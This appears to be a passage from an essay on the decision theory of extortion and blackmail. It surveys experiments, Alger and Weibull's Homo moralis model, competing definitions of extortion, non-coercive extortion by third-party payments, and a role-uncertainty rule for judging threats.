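These models clearly resemble Alice's problem. A strategy that extorts will also become a victim of extortion as it spreads through a single population, but it need not when the extortion is between two populations, just as an agent who is certain to be the stronger party has little to fear from a policy of extortion. The resemblance is limited, however, because no player in these models reasons about any of this, and a strategy becomes rarer only because it earns less.

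People don't always give in to these strategies, either. Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2014) had volunteers play 60 rounds against computer programs. Some programs were strongly or mildly extortionate, and others were generous, meaning they accepted more than their share of the loss when cooperation fell short. The extortionate programs outscored the people they played against but earned less than the generous programs, because their opponents refused to cooperate fully. Refusing lowered the opponents' own scores, but when an extorter takes three times her opponent's gain, she loses three points for each point he gives up.

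A later experiment suggests that such resistance has limits. Zhijian Wang and colleagues (2016) let people play for much longer and told them that their opponent was a computer. Extortion then earned more than generosity. People in the first experiment may have resisted partly because they hoped to change the opponent's behavior, or because they resented unfair treatment by an opponent who might have been human. Players did not switch roles in either experiment, so the results are better evidence about whether targets resist than about whether extorters hold back.

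### Partly Kantian agents

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) offer a way to reach restraint without asking Alice to treat her choice as evidence about anyone else's. In their model, an agent cares partly about her own payoff and partly about what her payoff would be if the other player did as she does. They call such an agent *Homo moralis*, and compare the second concern to Kant's idea that one should act only as one could wish everyone to act. If the second concern has weight *κ*, she maximizes

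(1 − *κ*) × (her payoff given what the other player does) + *κ* × (her payoff if he did the same).

When the two players have different roles, Alger and Weibull suppose that chance assigns them. "Doing the same" then means following the same policy, which covers both roles. Alice compared policies in this way before the toss.

Suppose that targets always pay. Whatever Bob's policy is, Alice averages $475 more by extorting than by refraining. If he adopted her policy, she would average $25 less. She should therefore refrain if

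475(1 − *κ*) − 25*κ* ≤ 0,

which requires *κ* to be at least 0.95. She has to give almost all the weight to what would happen if Bob did the same. This is the same figure as the one for correlation, but it has a different meaning. Alice may be certain that Bob would extort her whatever she does, and still refrain because of the kind of policy she wants to follow.

Few agents probably have a weight this high. Alger and Weibull show that evolution favors a *κ* equal to how much agents with the same preferences tend to meet each other. For siblings who each inherit their preferences from one parent at random, *κ* is one half. At this weight, Alice still prefers extortion by ½ × 475 − ½ × 25 = $225. If delivering each $1,000 payment cost the target $2,000, the required weight would fall to 0.475, which is below one half, so siblings would not extort each other.

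The model also depends on the roles actually being undecided. If Alice had only a 40% chance of getting the button, a weight of about 0.63 would be enough for her to refrain from extortion. If her chance were above about 51.3%, the required weight would exceed 1, so even an agent who cared only about what would happen if everyone did the same would extort.

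## Where bargaining ends and extortion begins

Alice's button is an easy case because it is useless except as a threat, and she and Bob agree that without a threat they would each keep $10,000. Many real threats are harder to classify, so agents who reason alike could all adopt a policy of never extorting and still harm one another if they disagreed about which demands count as extortion.

Suppose Alice's own case is clear to her, so she spares Bob and gives up $950. Carol follows the same policy, but there is a chance *d* that she will regard her demand on Alice as ordinary bargaining. Restraint then saves Alice only 1,000(1 − *d*), which is less than $950 if *d* is above 5%. Before the coin toss the problem is milder, because Alice is as likely to profit from such a mistake as to suffer from it. If everyone misclassifies a fraction *d* of threats, she loses 25*d* dollars on average, which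 is still better than losing $25 by extorting openly. (These calculations are new, as are the later ones about role uncertainty and retaliation.)

### Disagreements about the default

Whether a demand counts as extortion depends on the default, and the two sides often describe it differently. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans thought it obvious that there should be no nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviets thought it equally obvious that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Once the Americans had blockaded the island and Soviet ships were approaching, the default seemed to be nuclear war, and hardly any demand counts as extortion when the default is that bad. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes two superpowers as having no clear default between them, since neither can leave the contest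 or ignore it. Without a clear default, extortion and brinksmanship are essentially the same thing.

Disputes over pay have a similar problem. Suppose a company threatens to close a plant unless the workers accept a pay cut, and their union threatens to strike unless the company drops the cut. The union can argue that the default is the company's long-standing policy of decent pay. Management can argue that the default is a profitable company, which in a declining industry means lower pay. Whichever side is right about the default is being extorted by the other, because both of its options are worse than that default.

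Negotiators also try to change what counts as the default. A diplomat might say that he is happy with the current terms but can't promise to control his army once it arrives. And sometimes no default seems right. If one person has all the water and another has all the food, both will die unless they trade. Neither would choose that outcome, so it is an odd default to measure their demands against. But if the default is enough trade to keep both alive, refusing to trade is already a threat.

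The purest example of blackmail may be a photographer who catches an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures for a lot of money. But perhaps the couple happened to be in the background of another shot, and he charges a fee to suppress it. Perhaps he spends his time where such couples meet, hoping for extra income. Or perhaps he has no such plan, but photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living and change jobs, so only those near the couples remain. In every version, the couple faces the same choice between paying and exposure.

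*Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) describes a related puzzle in law. Many people feel intuitively that selling silence to a celebrity should be a crime, but this conflicts with the idea that there is nothing wrong with charging for information one may lawfully sell.

In practice, people rely on norms to decide what the default is, so extortion is clearest when the extorter also breaks a norm or betrays somebody's trust. But extortion isn't always unfair. Depending on the default, many boycotts by the American civil rights movement would count as extorting fair treatment.

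### The Baron and the sandal

Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, tries out a definition of blackmail that doesn't mention norms. In it, one person commits to doing X unless another does Y. X is against his interests, and he wouldn't do it if he knew the other person would never do Y. The other person would prefer that he not commit. If X is publishing letters about an affair and Y is paying him, this is textbook blackmail.

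But the definition also fits a man who values his trinket at £9 and vows to reject any offer of £10 or less. If he paid £500 for it and the buyer values it at £1,000, holding out for a better price seems reasonable, yet the formal structure is the same, and Armstrong could not formalize the difference.

A comic companion story applies much the same definition to the Baron and the Countess from *The Blackmail Equation*. The Baron gives their love letters to an acolyte, with orders to publish them unless the Countess hands over a priceless vase. This is clearly blackmail. (It also goes wrong, because a servant has broken the vase and she can't pay.) The Countess then acquires the left one of a pair of winged sandals, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The definition seems to fit everything the Baron does next:

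- He hurries to buy the right sandal so that he can sell it to her at an inflated price.
- He remembers that he already owns it, and cancels his order to give it to charity.
- When a puppy destroys it, he hires the god Hephaestus to make another, which leaves the god too busy to make one for her.
- Having spent 19.98 pieces of silver, he vows to accept no less than 20.
- He considers giving her the sandal as a gift and decides against it.

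The Baron takes each step to make the Countess pay, and she would rather he didn't. Yet it would be absurd to call the last step blackmail. If a policy of never extorting ruled it out, he would have to give her almost anything she wanted.

### Is the target worse off than without the threat?

In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, Nesov describes blackmail as a situation in which another agent's decision leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than the default, one of which is better for the blackmailer. In ordinary bargaining, the default is worse for you than the options. Under Nesov's definition, the owner of the trinket is not blackmailing a buyer, who can walk away, but the definition still requires a default.

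In *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, Armstrong describes a carmaker who agrees to make a car for £100. Black paint costs £1 and green costs £150, so the buyer, who much prefers black, doesn't bother to specify the color. The maker then commits to painting the car green, at a massive loss, unless the buyer pays another £10. Whether this is extortion depends on whether the default is a black car or a car of any color. A reader of the thread gave the example of "I'll do the laundry if you do the dishes", which is an offer if neither partner knows whose turn it is, but a threat if both expect the speaker to do the laundry anyway.

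Nesov also asks why the default should matter, since it can no longer happen once someone has made a threat. But without a default, not blowing up your car would look like charity. Nesov hypothesizes that "blackmail" is what it feels like when your mind advises you, for reasons you can't inspect, not to cooperate. That may well be true of people, but Alice can't use it to decide which threats to give up.

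The legal scholar Einer Elhauge has a more definite baseline. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), he calls a threat "contrived" if the person making it would not have carried out the threatened act had they been unable to threaten it. Otherwise it is a warning. Banning warnings would hurt both sides, because the act would go ahead and the two would lose the chance to agree on something better.

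Alice's threat is contrived, because she would never press the button for its own sake. A photographer who would otherwise have sold his pictures to a newspaper is giving a warning. But if he went looking for couples only because he could make them pay, his threat is contrived, even if he is now willing to publish. The photographer with no plan is probably making a contrived threat too, since Elhauge considers only the prediction, not the purpose.

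Elhauge's reason for banning contrived threats between parties to a contract resembles the argument from role uncertainty. After signing, one party might gain by threatening to break the contract unless she gets better terms. Before signing, both are better off if neither can make such threats, because otherwise they would adjust the price to allow for the threats and rely on the contract less.

An extorter might get around this test by changing what she wants. A reader of Nesov's post pointed out that, under a similar test, agents would have an incentive to make themselves sadistic so that their threats looked like offers. If Alice learned to enjoy ruining people, she would press the button even if she couldn't threaten anyone, and her demand for $1,000 would become the price of a warning. The reader suggested asking whether she would have changed herself if she hadn't expected people to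 respond to incentives.

### Does the target gain from being known to refuse?

Another test uses the target's reputation instead of the default. As another reader of Nesov's post observed, you want a trader to pick you and a threatener to pick somebody else. If Alice knows that Bob refuses threats, she leaves him alone and he is better off. But if a shopkeeper knows that Bob refuses to pay for things, Bob gets nothing and is worse off.

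Suppose Bob's neighbor plays loud music and wants $10 to turn it down. Whatever the neighbor's motive, Bob can either put up with the noise or pay $10 for quiet. If the neighbor plays the music because he loves it, he would keep playing even if he knew Bob would never pay, so Bob gains from being willing to deal. If he plays it only to collect the $10, he would stop if he knew Bob would never pay, so he is an extorter.

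The test can count ordinary bargaining as extortion. A buyer who values the trinket at £1,000 benefits if the owner, who values it at £9, knows that the buyer is willing to trade. But the buyer benefits even more if the owner knows that he will never pay more than £20. By that standard, any price above £20 is extortion, and the owner could make the same complaint about low offers. When a reader proposed a similar definition, Armstrong answered that the problem was that it covered every example so far.

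In the same discussion, Yudkowsky treated threats and prices separately. A threat is blackmail if the blackmailer would lose by carrying it out and so wouldn't bother threatening someone who would ignore it. Setting a price divides the gains from trade, and nobody has worked out in general what a fair division is. Yudkowsky left open whether a finished theory would treat these as one problem.

The test also covers threats that most people approve of. A kidnapper would be better off if the police knew that no threat could make him release his hostage. A purse snatcher would be better off if his victims knew that kicking and screaming wouldn't stop him. So the police and the purse's owner both count as extorters. The test might help a target decide which threats it would be better off ignoring, but an agent who gave up all such threats would also give up self-defense.

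### Does the threatener spend only to bargain?

A third proposal is that extortion means spending resources only to get a larger share at someone else's expense. A protection racket, for example, has to burn something down or at least show that it could, while an insurer can just describe the danger of fire. Nesov made a similar suggestion, that the default might be the outcome in which agents spend less of what they control merely as a means to something else, but didn't see how to make it precise.

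Alice's $50 and the Baron's money for a sandal he doesn't want are both spending of this kind, but a lot of ordinary bargaining involves such spending too. A worker may go to interviews for a job she would never take, just to get a raise. One reader of Nesov's post mentioned nineteenth-century train companies that put uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages so that more people would buy second-class tickets. People resent this, but few would call it extortion. The test also misses threats that cost nothing to make, as in Baumann's original example, unless we count the $500 Alice would spend if Bob refused.

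### Threatening to pay

Alice's threat to pay Bob's supplier to leave him is harder to classify. Ramírez and colleagues call such schemes "non-coercive extortion", and their main example is a game between two players, called Row and Column here, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Row plays Bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

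Row does better with Bottom and Column does better with Right, whatever the other does. So each gets 10, the best result either could have. An outsider now threatens Row with a binding commitment to give Column 3 whenever he plays Left, unless she pays the outsider 2. If Row refuses, Column gets 11 from Left and only 10 from Right, so he plays Left and Row ends up with 6. If she pays, she keeps 8. The outsider could have demanded anything less than 4 and promised Column anything more than 2.

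The scheme can work even if the reward goes to the victim. In a slightly different game, the outsider threatens to give Row a gift of 3 whenever she plays Top. Top then becomes her better choice, Column answers with Left, and she ends up with 7, including the gift, instead of 10. She would rather pay 2 to avoid the gift. *Game Manipulators* (2023) contains an earlier example of a threat to pay the target.

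Ramírez and colleagues find that 56.25% of all games with two players and two actions each are vulnerable to the first version, and about 16.7% to the second. In the vulnerable games, at least one player gets their best possible result in equilibrium and so has something to lose. Games in which both players get their best result are the most vulnerable, since the outsider can target either of them. These results assume that the players are rational and self-interested.

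Despite its name, this is extortion under the working definition. Row is worse off than the default whether she pays or refuses, and carrying out the threat costs the outsider 3. The threat is also contrived, and Row would gain from being known to refuse. But the scheme might not violate a norm against crossing other people's boundaries, like the one Critch proposes. The outsider takes nothing from Row and only offers money to Column, who then freely makes a choice that hurts Row. So an agent who gave up only threats of punishment could still use this scheme, and her copies could use it against her.

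Promises of payment can do harm in other settings too. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) finds that an efficient equilibrium may stop being sustainable once players can commit to payments, even with complete information and costless contracts.

The argument from role uncertainty doesn't depend on what we call the scheme. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be the outsider, Row or Column. If Row pays, her loss and the outsider's gain cancel. If she refuses, the three end up with a total of 14 instead of 20, so the agent loses 2 on average. Any chance that she refuses is therefore a reason to reject the scheme.

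### Choosing threats without defining extortion

An agent choosing before the toss may not need the word "extortion". For any kind of threat, she can compare a world in which everyone who has the chance makes it with one in which nobody does. She should reject the threat if her expected loss in the weaker role, weighted by her chance of being in that role, exceeds her expected gain in the stronger role, weighted the same way. If both roles are equally likely, she rejects Alice's threat, because it gains the extorter $950 and costs the target $1,000.

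This rule is new, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* comes close to it. Baumann suggests that the test may be whether a mechanism benefits or harms the average agent, compared with a world without it. For example, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion of an egoist who wouldn't otherwise help, but the average person has reason to support it.

The rule also allows some threats of retaliation. Suppose a coin toss makes one player a raider and the other a defender. The raider can take goods worth $2,000 to him, but the raid would cost the defender $3,000, including damage. For $50, the defender can set up a credible threat to retaliate. Retaliating would cost the raider $4,000 and the defender another $1,000.

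| What happens | Raider | Defender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, and the raider attacks | +$2,000 | −$3,000 | −$500 |
| The threat deters the raider | $0 | −$50 | −$25 |
| The raider attacks anyway, and the defender retaliates | −$2,000 | −$4,050 | −$3,025 |

If the threat always works, it leaves the defender $2,950 better off and the raider $2,000 worse off, so the rule allows it. If a fraction *f* of raiders attack anyway, the average result is −25 − 3,000*f*, which is better than the −500 expected without the threat only if *f* is below about 16%. If retaliation destroyed $10,000 in total instead of $5,000, the limit would fall to about 9%, so a harsher threat has to deter a larger share of raiders to be worthwhile.

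A player with more than about a 60% chance of being the raider would reject even a threat that always worked.

If both players follow the same policy, though, they do better by never raiding. They then average $0, and paying $50 for a threat is a waste. Deterrence is useful only against agents who don't share this policy. An agent who would never raid anyone loses nothing if others can deter her, so she can judge the threat only by how it affects the defender. Threatening outsiders is worthwhile even if up to about 74% of them would attack anyway. But she also has to consider that a defender might mistake her for a raider.

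The rule forbids some threats that most people would accept. Suppose a thief can take $1,000 without doing any damage, so he gains what his victim loses. If a threat costs the victim $50 and always deters the thief, it leaves the victim $950 better off and the thief $1,000 worse off, the same figures as in Alice's extortion of Bob. Behind the veil, preventing a transfer that wastes nothing isn't worth even $50, no matter who owned the money. Theft usually causes additional losses, and risk aversion makes it worse. But someone who thinks property rights matter in themselves would need a separate reason to defend them.

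The photographer is easier to judge under this rule, because nobody has to settle what the default was or what he intended. The couple's payment cancels out, which leaves the time he spends waiting for couples and the harm he does by publishing when they can't pay. But a deceived husband might be glad to see the pictures, and an agent who could have been that husband has to count that too.

In principle, the Americans and the Soviets could also have applied the rule without agreeing on a default, by comparing a world in which great powers threaten war over missiles near their borders with one in which they don't. But they would have had to estimate how often such threats lead to war and agree that the rule covered the missiles in Turkey as well as those in Cuba.
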